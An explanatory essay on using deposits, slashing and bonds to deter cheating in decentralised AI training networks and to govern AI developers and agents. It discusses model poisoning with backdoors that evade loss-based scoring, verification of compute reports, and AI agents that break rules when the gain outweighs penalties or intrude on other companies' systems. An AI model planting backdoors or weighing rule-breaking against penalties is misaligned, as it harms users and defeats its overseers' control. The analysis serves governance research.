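Some accusers may only want to cause delay. *Solutions to Delay Attacks on Rollups* describes attackers who try to stop a system from confirming any results, without trying to get a false one accepted. In a training network, a competitor could similarly make one weak accusation after another to keep a provider's deposit locked. Keeping the $9.35 million deposit locked would cost the provider $39,000 a month, so even the threat of this could be used for extortion. Accusers who lose should compensate the provider for the delay, and the network should hear all accusations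 about a job together so that accusers can't extend the lock by making them one at a time.

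## What do existing AI training networks penalise in practice?

Covenant-72B, the largest open training run when Lidin and colleagues published it in March 2026, penalised bad work by paying less for it. Contributors paid a fee to join but put up no deposit, so there was nothing to slash. Some other networks take deposits, but mostly to guarantee something other than training.

### How Templar scores an update

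Lidin and colleagues did both of their training runs on Templar, a section (or "subnet") of the Bittensor blockchain. Each subnet sets its own rules for judging work. Templar's validators use a system called Gauntlet to score what contributors submit, whereas Ethereum's validators vote on blocks.

In each round, contributors train on data assigned to them and publish an update. A validator tries the update on its own copy of the model and measures the error on a random sample of text before and after:

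score = L(θ) − L(θ − sΔ)

L is the error, θ is the model's weights, Δ is the update and s is a small step size. An update that lowers the error from 2.50 to 2.48 scores 0.02, and one that raises it from 2.50 to 2.55 scores −0.05.

Scores from a single round are noisy, and in the 2025 run the validators could compare only five contributors per round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank those five, and updates a long-term rating for each.

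To catch copying, the validator also compares how much an update helps on the contributor's assigned data with how much it helps on other data. An update trained on the assigned data should help more there. A copied update shows no such advantage, so the copier's score drifts towards zero. In the Covenant-72B run, a contributor whose update helped more on other data got a negative score.

Finally, Gauntlet runs quick checks for lateness, wrong file formats and models that have fallen out of sync with everyone else's. Each failure multiplies the contributor's score by 0.75. Pay depends on the square of the difference between a contributor's score and the lowest score in the group. If the lowest score is zero and nothing else changes, five failures leave a contributor with 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of their score and about 6% of their pay.

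Squaring the scores also discourages people from registering under several names. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten accounts with one GPU each would have a combined weight of 10, and one account with all ten GPUs a weight of 100. Only the 15 best contributors' updates went into the 2025 model, so a low score also kept bad work out of it.

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* describes a similar approach on another Bittensor subnet, which used to give the whole reward to the winner and now pays contributors in proportion to their measured work.

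Gauntlet doesn't try to prove that anyone broke a rule. Lidin and colleagues want contributors to be free to improve on the standard training script, for example by using more data than the network asked for. Verde and OVIG, the replay systems described earlier, would treat such a change as a mismatch. Because Templar doesn't require a fixed computation, it can't prove that a compute claim is false.

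Lidin and colleagues admit two weaknesses. The first is that a contributor could send one very large harmful update before their score has time to fall, so the software rescales updates to stop any one from dominating. The second is malicious behaviour that the scoring doesn't detect. A backdoor that leaves the model's ordinary predictions unchanged would barely affect the error on a random sample, so a poisoner who otherwise trains well could be among the best-paid contributors.

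### Do Bittensor's validators lose their stake?

The penalties in Bittensor's own documentation differ from the loss of stake that companies selling Bittensor services often describe. Lidin and colleagues' 2025 paper also describes validators' tokens as "placed at risk".

To score contributors, a validator needs a stake weight of at least 1,000 and must rank among the subnet's top 64 participants. According to Bittensor, each unit of the subnet's own token, alpha, counts as 1, and each unit of the main coin, TAO, counts as 0.18, so 820 alpha and 1,000 TAO would just meet the stake requirement.

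A validator that drops below either threshold loses its permit to score. If it then stops earning and all 256 places on the subnet are full, a newcomer may replace it. The guide mentions no loss of stake with this expulsion. Kiln's *Bittensor (TAO)*, documentation from a company that runs validators for customers, lists slashing as "None". It also says that holders can withdraw at any time, without the delay that slashing depends on.

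Part of the confusion may come from the word "bond". In Bittensor, a bond is a validator's claim on rewards from a contributor it has rated. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* explains what happens if a validator rates a contributor more highly than the consensus does. The software pulls the rating behind the bond back towards the consensus:

adjusted rating = (1 − β)W + βC

If a validator rates a contributor 0.8, the consensus is 0.5 and the penalty strength β is 0.5, the adjusted rating is 0.65. The validator then earns less from that contributor. A preview version of Bittensor's documentation calls this "β slashing", which is easy to misunderstand because the validator keeps its tokens.

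### A deposit that validators can freeze but not take

In July 2026, Bittensor introduced something closer to a deposit for contributors. Until then, the blockchain kept the whole registration fee. Bittensor's *The V437 Upgrade* (2026) points out that such a fee can't be used to punish anything a contributor does after paying it. By the time validators catch a cheat, the cheat has already collected the rewards and can register again under a new name.

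Bittensor subnets can now lock part of the registration price as a deposit and return it gradually as the contributor earns rewards. The network's *Registration collateral* states that the blockchain itself never judges contributors. If validators think a contributor is cheating, they stop scoring that contributor, who then earns nothing. The rest of the deposit therefore stays locked, possibly forever.

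This differs from slashing in that nobody has to prove a fault and the contributor still owns the tokens. If the validators realise they made a mistake, they can resume scoring and the deposit starts to unlock again, which is an advantage over destroying the deposit. But validators with most of the stake can freeze an honest contributor's deposit without giving a reason.

Contributors on a Bittensor subnet share a pool of rewards in proportion to their scores, so excluding one raises the others' pay. A validator with an interest in some of the contributors could therefore gain from excluding their competitors. Bittensor argues that nobody profits from freezing a deposit, because the money doesn't go to anyone, but that argument doesn't account for this gain.

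Whether the deposit deters cheating depends on the numbers. Let T be the total registration price, p the share of it that the subnet locks, and k the amount it releases for each unit of reward earned. Someone who earns E before validators stop scoring them makes a profit of

E + min(kE, pT) − T

Bittensor gives the example of a subnet that pays for trading signals. A contributor submits trades that look excellent for months, earning 80 TAO before the trades collapse. If the contributor paid a fee of 10 TAO, they make a profit of 70. Bittensor recommends keeping the fee at 10 TAO but locking 90% of it, with k set to 0.2, and claims that this makes the cheating unprofitable.

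If the total price stays the same, a refundable deposit can never cost a cheat more than a non-refundable fee. The deposit here is 9 TAO, and the subnet has returned all of it by the time the cheat has earned 45 TAO. After earning 80 TAO, the cheat has made 80 + 9 − 10 = 79 TAO, which is more than before.

The deposit works only if the subnet also raises the price. Suppose it keeps 10 TAO as a fee and locks another 90. The same cheat, who earns 80 TAO, gets back 20% of that, or 16 TAO, and loses 4 TAO overall. An honest contributor still pays only 10 TAO in the end, but has to earn 450 TAO to recover the whole deposit. Another example in Bittensor's upgrade notes does raise the price, from 100 to about 600, and the amount a cheat has to earn to break even rises from 100 to 400.

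In training, the network could also return a poisoner's whole deposit before anyone has looked for a backdoor. The deposit unlocks according to how much a contributor has earned, and a poisoner whose updates score well earns as much as anyone else. Contributors can choose to keep a minimum amount locked, and validators can refuse to score those who don't, so a subnet could require a minimum until it had tested the model. Bittensor describes this option for a market in rented GPUs, where each machine needs a deposit of 25 alpha. If the owner withdraws a machine while a customer is renting it, validators stop scoring the owner and the deposit stays locked.

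Taostats' *Miner registration collateral* confirms that the new deposits are available on the main network but off until a subnet turns them on. They came too late for Covenant-72B, and Templar's developer, Covenant AI, had already announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Covenant AI complained of "punitive actions" by Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, who co-wrote the Gauntlet paper with Lidin, and alleged that he still controlled the network. TAO fell 15% before partly recovering, which would have reduced the value of any deposit held in it. If the allegation is true, what happens to a subnet could depend on one person as well as on the published rules.

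### Choosing the participants

Two companies that train models over the internet, Prime Intellect and Nous Research, have relied on vetting participants to keep cheats out. Lidin and colleagues report that Prime Intellect accepted only approved participants for INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, and that Nous Research did the same for Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights trained on its Psyche network. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 groups of machines at a time. With so few, an organiser can find out who runs each one and drop anyone who causes trouble, so a deposit would add little.

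In 2025, Prime Intellect's next run, INTELLECT-2, let anyone take part, but only by generating the practice answers that the model then learned from in reinforcement learning. Contributors had to put up a stake, which they could lose for faking the work, though this was on a test network and the tokens weren't real money. Generating answers means running a model that already exists, which is much easier to check than an update to its weights.

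### Gensyn started with betting

Gensyn is probably the company best prepared to slash people for false compute claims, since its researchers designed Verde. But the first application on its main network is Delphi, a prediction market. *Gensyn's Vision*, a page on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, lists Delphi's launch on that network as April 22, 2026. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* described the main network as still a few weeks away, so Delphi may have opened to users before moving to it.

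According to Gensyn's announcement, an AI model decides who has won each bet on Delphi. As with Judge, anyone can rerun the model to check its decision, so Gensyn is using its work on repeatable arithmetic to check a finished model's output rather than its training.

Gensyn doesn't seem to offer paid training on its main network yet, so it has no trainers there to slash. Binance's page lists Delphi as the only existing product. Gensyn's best-known training product, RL Swarm, let computers across the internet take part in reinforcement learning, but Gensyn's documentation now lists it in an archive of test-network products that the company no longer actively maintains. In a December 2025 press release, Gensyn reported more than 2 million trained models and 165,000 users on the test network, and named "staking & security" among the purposes of its new token.

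### Slashing for a model's answers

EigenLayer, Eigen Labs' platform for putting one deposit behind several services, does have real slashing, which went live on April 17, 2025, although some later web pages say 2026. EigenLayer's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* reported 40 services on the main network at the time and more than 2,000 operators, the companies and individuals who do the work.

Each service writes its own slashing conditions, and operators choose which services to join. An operator sets aside part of its stake for a service, and only that service can slash that part. This prevents an operator from putting the same deposit behind ten jobs and cheating on all of them. Other people delegate much of the stake to operators, and they also lose some of it if their operator breaks the rules.

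At first, the platform could only destroy slashed funds. Since July 2025, services have also been able to redirect them, for instance to compensate customers.

The two partners EigenLayer featured at launch were LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, and Infura's network for supplying blockchain data. A training network could also use EigenLayer to collect penalties, but it would have to write its own rule for what counts as bad training and find someone to apply it, because EigenLayer can't determine whether a contributor poisoned the model.

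EigenAI, another Eigen Labs project, comes closer to AI training, but it does inference, which means using a finished model. It runs language models so that the same request always produces exactly the same output. Anyone who doubts an answer can have the request run again, and if the two outputs differ, the operator is at fault.

Crynux, a network that pays people to use their GPUs, similarly checks results by giving the same job to three nodes and comparing what they return. A node that disagrees with the other two risks its stake. As with Verde, this catches one dishonest node but not three that cheat in the same way, and two that collude could get the honest one slashed.

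Inference suits this kind of penalty because a checker needs only the model, the request and the settings, and can repeat the work quickly. Repeating a stretch of training takes far more data and may mean running thousands of steps. But repeating inference would not catch a model that someone poisoned during training, or a mistaken verdict from Judge.

### What the academic designs would slash

Researchers have been more willing than companies to propose exact penalties. *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* describes a system that can include 10,000 or more phones, each training on its owner's data. Each phone adds random numbers to its update, and these cancel out when a committee adds up all the updates. The committee learns the total but can't see any one phone's update.

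The committee's members lose part of their stake for three faults:

- 30% for an invalid proof that they added up the updates correctly
- 20% for selectively restoring the updates of phones that disconnected, so as to favour certain contributors
- 10% for a failure that stops the round from finishing

All three are faults in combining updates, not poisoning, so the penalties don't apply to people who only train. Contributors must stake perhaps $10 to $50 to join, but this is meant to make fake accounts expensive.

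The design deals with poisoning in other ways. If the updates vary unusually widely, the committee discards the most extreme values. It then tests the combined model for toxic language, leaks of personal information and unfairness. If the model fails any test, the customers get their money back and no contributor is paid. One successful poisoner could therefore cost thousands of honest contributors their pay for that round without losing any stake.

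Privacy causes much of the difficulty. The committee can't slash the owner of a poisoned update if it can't see whose update was poisoned. The design also lowers contributors' reputations, and therefore their pay, when their updates differ greatly from the total, but it's hard to see how anyone could measure that difference while the updates are hidden. Nobody has built the system.

*ZK-HybridFL* (Taherpour and Wang, 2026) proposes a system in which participants use zero-knowledge proofs to show how well their updated models perform on private test data. Other participants prefer to build on the updates with the lowest error, so poor updates gradually drop out. The system slashes participants who wrongly dispute someone else's work. This discourages false accusations, but the system relies on error scores rather than slashing to deal with poisoning.

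The proof shows only that the model got the stated result on the data its trainer committed to. The trainer chose that data and could leave out anything that might reveal a backdoor. Taherpour and Wang report that their system withstood large numbers of malicious and idle participants, but they tested it only in simulations.

### Slashed, frozen or just paid less

The live systems and the two academic designs differ as follows:

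| System | Who puts up a stake or deposit | What leads to a penalty | Who decides | What the culprit loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templar, 2025 and 2026 runs | Validators, but not contributors | Unhelpful, copied or late updates | Validators | Pay and a place in the training round |
| Bittensor validators | Validators and their backers | Overrating contributors, or earning too little | The network's software, from all validators' scores | Rewards, the permit to score and eventually their place |
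| Bittensor's optional deposit | Contributors | Anything that makes validators stop scoring them | Validators | Access to whatever is still locked |
| EigenLayer | Operators and their backers | Whatever the service specifies | The service's rules | Part of the stake |
| Crynux | Nodes | A result that differs from two others | Comparison of the results | The stake |
| *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (not built) | Committee members, plus a small stake from contributors | Three faults in combining updates | Anyone who checks the proofs | 10% to 30% of a committee member's stake |
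| ZK-HybridFL (simulated) | All participants | Wrongly disputing someone's work | The system's challenge process | Part of the stake |

Systems that can take a deposit mostly do so for faults that someone can check by repeating a calculation or verifying a proof. Systems that judge the quality of training updates respond to poor ones by paying less or leaving them out. Bittensor's new deposit falls between these two approaches because validators can freeze it based on their own judgment, but they can also reverse the freeze.

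Some proposals are exceptions. The early schemes by Harris and Waggoner and by Lihu and colleagues would confiscate deposits for doubtful data or suspicious gradients, but neither has run at scale. OVIG would slash trainers, but only for false computation.

There is no well-documented case of a training network taking real money from a contributor's deposit for bad training. Without a slashing record like Ethereum's, we can't tell how often a training network would slash honest contributors by mistake, or whether the threat would deter cheats.

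Mistakes in scoring are easier to recover from than mistakes in slashing. If Gauntlet underrates a good update because of an unlucky sample of text, the contributor loses a little pay and can make it up in later rounds, whereas a slashed deposit is gone. But scoring can take away only future earnings, and a poisoner who has already planted a backdoor may not want them.

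## Could deposits help govern AI developers outside blockchains?

Deposits don't require a blockchain. Builders, importers and people awaiting trial put up bonds too, and an official or a judge decides whether they lose them. A judge can read documents and question witnesses, and so can establish many facts that a smart contract can't observe. But a judge can be slow, expensive or mistaken, and a regulator can decide not to collect a bond.

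### Bonds for closing a mine

Mining has one of the best-documented bond systems. In the United States, the Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires coal companies to restore the land they dig up. Before a company gets a permit, it must submit a restoration plan and put up a bond. The regulator, usually a state agency, sets the amount at what it would cost to have someone else finish the work if the company abandoned it. The company can hand over cash or other collateral, or buy a surety bond, which is an insurer's promise to pay if the company doesn't do the work.

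Inspectors must make at least one partial visit a month and one complete visit a quarter. The regulator can release 60% of the bond once the company has refilled the pit, regraded the land and controlled the drainage, and more once plants are growing. It keeps the rest for at least five years after the last major seeding, or ten in dry areas, in case the plants die. Neighbours can object before each release.

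If the company abandons the site, the regulator spends the bond on finishing the job and returns anything left over. If the bond is too small, the company still owes the difference. Slashing is different because a validator loses its deposit whether or not it did any damage.

Mine cleanup bonds have often been too small. When the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt in 1992, the bond held by the state covered only a small part of a cleanup that cost well over $100 million. Engineers can estimate the cost of moving earth fairly well, but the cost of treating polluted water is harder to estimate because treatment may last for decades.

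Some bonds had no money behind them, because the 1977 law lets regulators accept a self-bond, which is a promise from a company that looks financially strong. Alpha Natural Resources had $411 million in self-bonds with Wyoming when it went bankrupt in 2015, and the state settled for a priority claim of $61 million, about 15% of that. Wyoming avoided the loss only because a new owner took over the mines and bought outside bonds. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonds.

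A regulator can also decide not to collect bonds because doing so would leave it with costs it can't cover. West Virginia capped its mining bonds at $5,000 an acre and relied on a shared fund to cover the remaining cleanup costs. In 2020 a company with more than 100 mining permits ran out of money, and the state asked a court to appoint a receiver instead of forfeiting the bonds, because so many forfeitures at once would have overwhelmed the fund.

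Mining is a fairly easy case for bonds, since inspectors can see the damage and engineers can estimate most of the repair cost. Some of an AI developer's duties can also be priced, such as keeping a model's weights secure after the developer goes out of business, and a bond could pay someone else to take over. The damage a stolen or backdoored model might do is much harder to price than a mine cleanup.

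### Developers who report their own computing power

A bond might, for example, enforce the duty to report how much computation went into a model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations counts as posing systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. A US executive order set a similar threshold of 10²⁶ until the government revoked it in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both systems relied on developers to report their own figures.

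California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also uses the 10²⁶ threshold to decide which developers it covers, and the largest face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

Suppose a developer had to leave a deposit with the regulator and would lose it for reporting a false figure. Training Meta's Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, according to figures cited by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. If a developer did the same training run but reported 0.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the European threshold, an inspector could check the report in two ways.

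The first uses the size of the model and its training data. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text, and Llama 3.1 trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The second uses the hardware's speed. If each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the real run takes 67 days and the reported one would take only 16. Electricity bills and the data centre's logs would show about seven more weeks of heavy use than the reported run needs.

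The developer could say that the chips were serving customers or running unrelated experiments in those seven weeks, so the bills alone wouldn't justify taking the deposit. An inspector would also need the training logs, the data records and perhaps testimony from staff. Honest developers may also count computation differently, for instance by leaving out failed runs or the work of generating synthetic data. A fair rule would define what counts, tolerate modest errors, and allow forfeiture only if the developer knew the figure was false or had no reasonable basis for it.

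In Europe, the Commission could make the first decision, since it can already demand documents and evaluate models, and the EU's Court of Justice could hear the appeal. But the Commission can already fine such a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion and has the money to pay, so a $100 million deposit would add little. It would matter more for a start-up, or for a company created for one training run and then dissolved.

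The bigger obstacle is detecting false reports. In a September 2026 letter to the US Senate published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into whether AI companies keep even their own safety commitments. The groups want compulsory independent audits. A deposit can't replace those audits, because taking it from a developer requires evidence that the report was false.

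### Checking what a data centre has run

The same difficulty is worse between countries, where an inspector may be a foreign rival. A verifier wants to know which model, data and code a data centre used, and the owner wants to keep all three secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) examines which international agreements on AI could be verified and what tools this would take. Scher (2025) reviews possible mechanisms, roughly estimates their feasibility and development time, and describes the research as being at an early stage.

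*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a design for parties that don't trust each other:

1. Devices called network taps record fingerprints of the traffic between the data centre's machines. The owner can't predict which link the verifier will sample, or when.
2. The owner keeps the underlying records.
3. The verifier later picks some of the fingerprints at random, and the owner has to produce the matching records.
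4. The owner enters these into a secure environment, which repeats the computation and discloses only the answer that both sides agreed it could give.

The verifier has to trust that environment to give an accurate answer, and the owner has to trust it not to leak anything else. The design relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring to justify that trust. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace these measures later if they become practical.

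Deposits would probably cover training last. A commenter on the post suggests starting with inference and auditing models after training until the training itself can be verified. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no technical method yet existed for checking claims about training.

Few people have worked on this. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop where about 40 people met to plan verification for future treaties. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers attended the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which examined how outsiders can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them.

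So by late 2026, workload verification could not supply evidence good enough for a large automatic penalty. A mismatch between a data centre's fingerprints and its records would be a good reason to send inspectors, who could check whether a faulty chip or a misconfigured tap had caused it. Taps also provide no information about undeclared data centres. Even in declared ones, the taps that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose record only traffic between machines, so they miss traffic between chips inside the same machine.

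Even with better evidence, a deposit wouldn't deter a government that thought advanced AI was vital to its security. Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022, and the war in Ukraine continued. Russia hadn't put up that money as a bond, but few arms-control deposits would be as large. Two countries using deposits to enforce an agreement would also need a third party that they both trusted to hold the money and to rule against either of them.

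Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention as examples of existing treaties that rely on inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for routine visits to declared sites. It also lets a member demand a special inspection of a suspected violator, but no member ever has. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. If governments hesitate even to request an inspection, they would probably hesitate to confiscate a rival's deposit.

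### A supplier under contract

Deposits are easier to use between companies. A developer that buys data or computing power can have the supplier put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until both sides have done what they promised. Another option is a standby letter of credit, in which the supplier's bank promises to pay if the developer presents certain documents. For example, the contract might require a named auditor's certificate that the supplier's training failed a replay.

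A letter of credit works much like a smart contract. The bank checks whether the documents match the agreed description, not whether they are true, and courts generally intervene only for fraud. The developer gets paid quickly, and any dispute about what happened comes afterwards. A letter of credit also has the same weakness, because payment depends on whoever signs the certificate.

For harder questions, the two companies can appoint an arbitrator, a private judge whose decision courts will enforce. The evidence and the person judging it could differ by type of breach:

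| Breach | Evidence for forfeiting the deposit | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| The provider skipped or altered training steps | Two independent replays that miss the agreed limits by a wide margin | A technical expert named in the contract |
| The supplier lied about where data came from | The supplier's signed statement, plus source files or witnesses that contradict it | An arbitrator |
| The supplier poisoned the data | A working trigger, the signed examples behind it, and messages or payments that show intent | An arbitrator or a court |

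A human arbitrator helps most with the second row, because they can order the supplier to produce invoices, drafts and the names of its writers. If the supplier claims to have commissioned answers from 500 doctors but has no such records, the arbitrator can conclude that the claim is false.

Contract law also limits the size of the forfeit. US courts generally won't enforce a fixed sum that is unreasonably large compared with the expected or actual loss. English courts ask whether the sum is out of all proportion to the innocent party's legitimate interest. But a deposit large enough to deter cheating can exceed the loss in any one case. In the earlier example of a $120,000 training job, deterring a $1 million backdoor took a deposit of $9.35 million. A developer might persuade a court that a backdoor could do that much harm, but could not do so if the provider had only skipped $1,000 worth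 of training. The contract should therefore set separate amounts for different breaches.

### Insurance comes up more often than bonds

California has a rule of this kind for driverless cars. Before testing them on public roads, a company must show that it can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a surety bond or proof that it can insure itself. The rule suits cars because insurers have a century of experience with crashes and it is usually clear whose car was involved.

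Proposals for AI more broadly have mostly favoured insurance. In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's 2022 liability proposal didn't include this requirement, and the Commission dropped the proposal in 2025.

In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that a developer of advanced AI could cause a catastrophe too large for any court to make it pay for. He proposed that courts impose punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and that developers carry insurance so that they could pay. Developers would then have to take the larger risk into account before a catastrophe happened. Insurance also has an advantage over a cash deposit in escrow, because the insurer would have a reason to inspect the developer and charge it more for taking risks.

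Recent American proposals focus on who is liable rather than on setting money aside. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, published a model bill for US states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. The institute says this would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. The bill would also allow lawsuits for six years after an injury is discovered, which would help when a backdoor stays hidden for a long time. It would void contracts that make someone else cover a developer's liability.

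The draft SAFE AI Act would add federal liability. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That would cover, for example, an agent that broke into another company's systems without being told to.

The act is not law. Its three sponsors published an outline on November 19, 2026, and the text of a discussion draft on December 2, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Only one of the three is a Republican. Most measures would take effect 18 months after the act became law. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs says the act would be enforced through civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, and doesn't mention a bond.

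### Penalties for AI agents

AI agents increasingly trade, negotiate and spend money for their owners. In 2025, Ethereum developers proposed ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on a blockchain. The standard allows for services in which checkers put up a stake and rerun an agent's work, but those services would have to set any penalties.

Alston and colleagues, whose research the Ethereum Foundation funded, explain why automatic penalties suit some tasks better than others. If the rules are complete and known in advance, strangers who share neither a language nor values can work together, because each knows exactly what will cost them money. Nobody can enforce the rules selectively, either.

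That works only if someone can list the forbidden acts beforehand. An agent that manages investments will meet situations nobody foresaw, and a rule that leaves it no discretion may force a bad decision. If it has discretion, an observer may not be able to tell from a bad result whether the agent broke its instructions or made a reasonable choice that turned out badly.

Alston and colleagues imagine a trading agent that finds a very profitable way to bet on a fall in prices. The bet might harm the wider market, damage the owner's other investments or expose the owner to a lawsuit. A rule against losing money wouldn't prevent it, and banning all bets on falling prices would also rule out many sensible ones.

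Alston and colleagues nevertheless expect agents to need penalties. When agents act for many different owners in the same market, each can leave the others worse off. They suggest that every agent entering such a market should know about, and be subject to, the same automatic or partly automatic penalties. Their example from blockchains is an AI agent that by December 2024 had collected enough ETH to become an Ethereum validator, which would expose it to slashing.

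Alston and colleagues acknowledge that an AI agent doesn't mind losing money the way a person does. They conclude that its designers would have to build the penalty into the agent's goal to make it suitably cautious. But an agent that weighs penalties against profits may break a rule whenever the gain is larger than the expected penalty.

The deposit probably influences the owner more than the agent, since the owner can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. LawAI makes a related recommendation to Congress that the law assign liability to a responsible person or company when a model acts without human oversight. Without such liability, an owner could give an agent a small deposit and treat it as the most they could lose.

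Deposits could work well for the few rules that leave an agent no discretion, such as a spending limit or a ban on selling the same item twice. The agent's signed transactions would be enough to prove a violation, much as two conflicting signed votes prove equivocation. A rule such as "act in the customer's best interest" would still need a judge to decide whether the agent had broken it.

One blockchain, Q, combines the two approaches. Its constitution specifies in advance what deserves a penalty, but a group of participants, many of whom have revealed their real names and expertise, decides whether to propose one and how large it should be. Alston and colleagues found this arrangement too rare for anyone to compare its results with those of automatic systems yet.

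### Why not just sue, fine or vet them?

Anonymous networks use deposits because they have few other ways to punish anyone. A government can locate a large AI company, fine it after a violation, and prosecute executives who lie. None of this requires the company to lock up money in advance, and the penalty can reflect what happened.

Large deposits would also favour companies that are already big. Suppose a regulator requires a $100 million bond, which would do little to restrain an established company. An insurer might charge that company 1% a year, or $1 million, but ask a start-up with no profits for the full amount as collateral. If the start-up could otherwise earn 10% a year by investing that money in its business, the bond would cost it $10 million a year.

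But fines and lawsuits are worth little against a company that has run out of money. Suppose a developer goes bankrupt with $200 million in assets and $1 billion in debts, and all its creditors rank equally. A hospital with a $50 million claim for damage from a backdoor would get $10 million. If the developer had put up a $50 million surety bond for such claims, the insurer would owe the hospital the full amount, regardless of what the developer had left. Wyoming lacked this protection because Alpha's self-bond was backed only by Alpha's own promise to pay.

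A deposit can also pay out faster than a lawsuit. A lawsuit may take years, even before appeals, and a small victim might accept a poor settlement because it needs the money. A letter of credit can pay within days. Surety bonds are often slower because the insurer can investigate and dispute the claim, and no bond pays quickly if people still disagree about who planted the backdoor.

Insurance can also protect victims if a developer goes bankrupt, and it can cover larger sums because an insurer spreads the risk over many customers. But policies often exclude deliberate wrongdoing, so a victim of sabotage might get nothing. A surety bond can cover deliberate breaches because the insurer expects to recover the money from the company that bought the bond. The insurer will therefore want to know a lot about a developer before issuing one.

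Neither bonds nor insurance would compensate anyone for a true catastrophe, since the insurer might not survive it either. Examining developers and their models before release makes more sense for risks of that size. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues also report that a White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. If those auditors get real access, they could also provide the evidence a court or regulator would need before taking a deposit.
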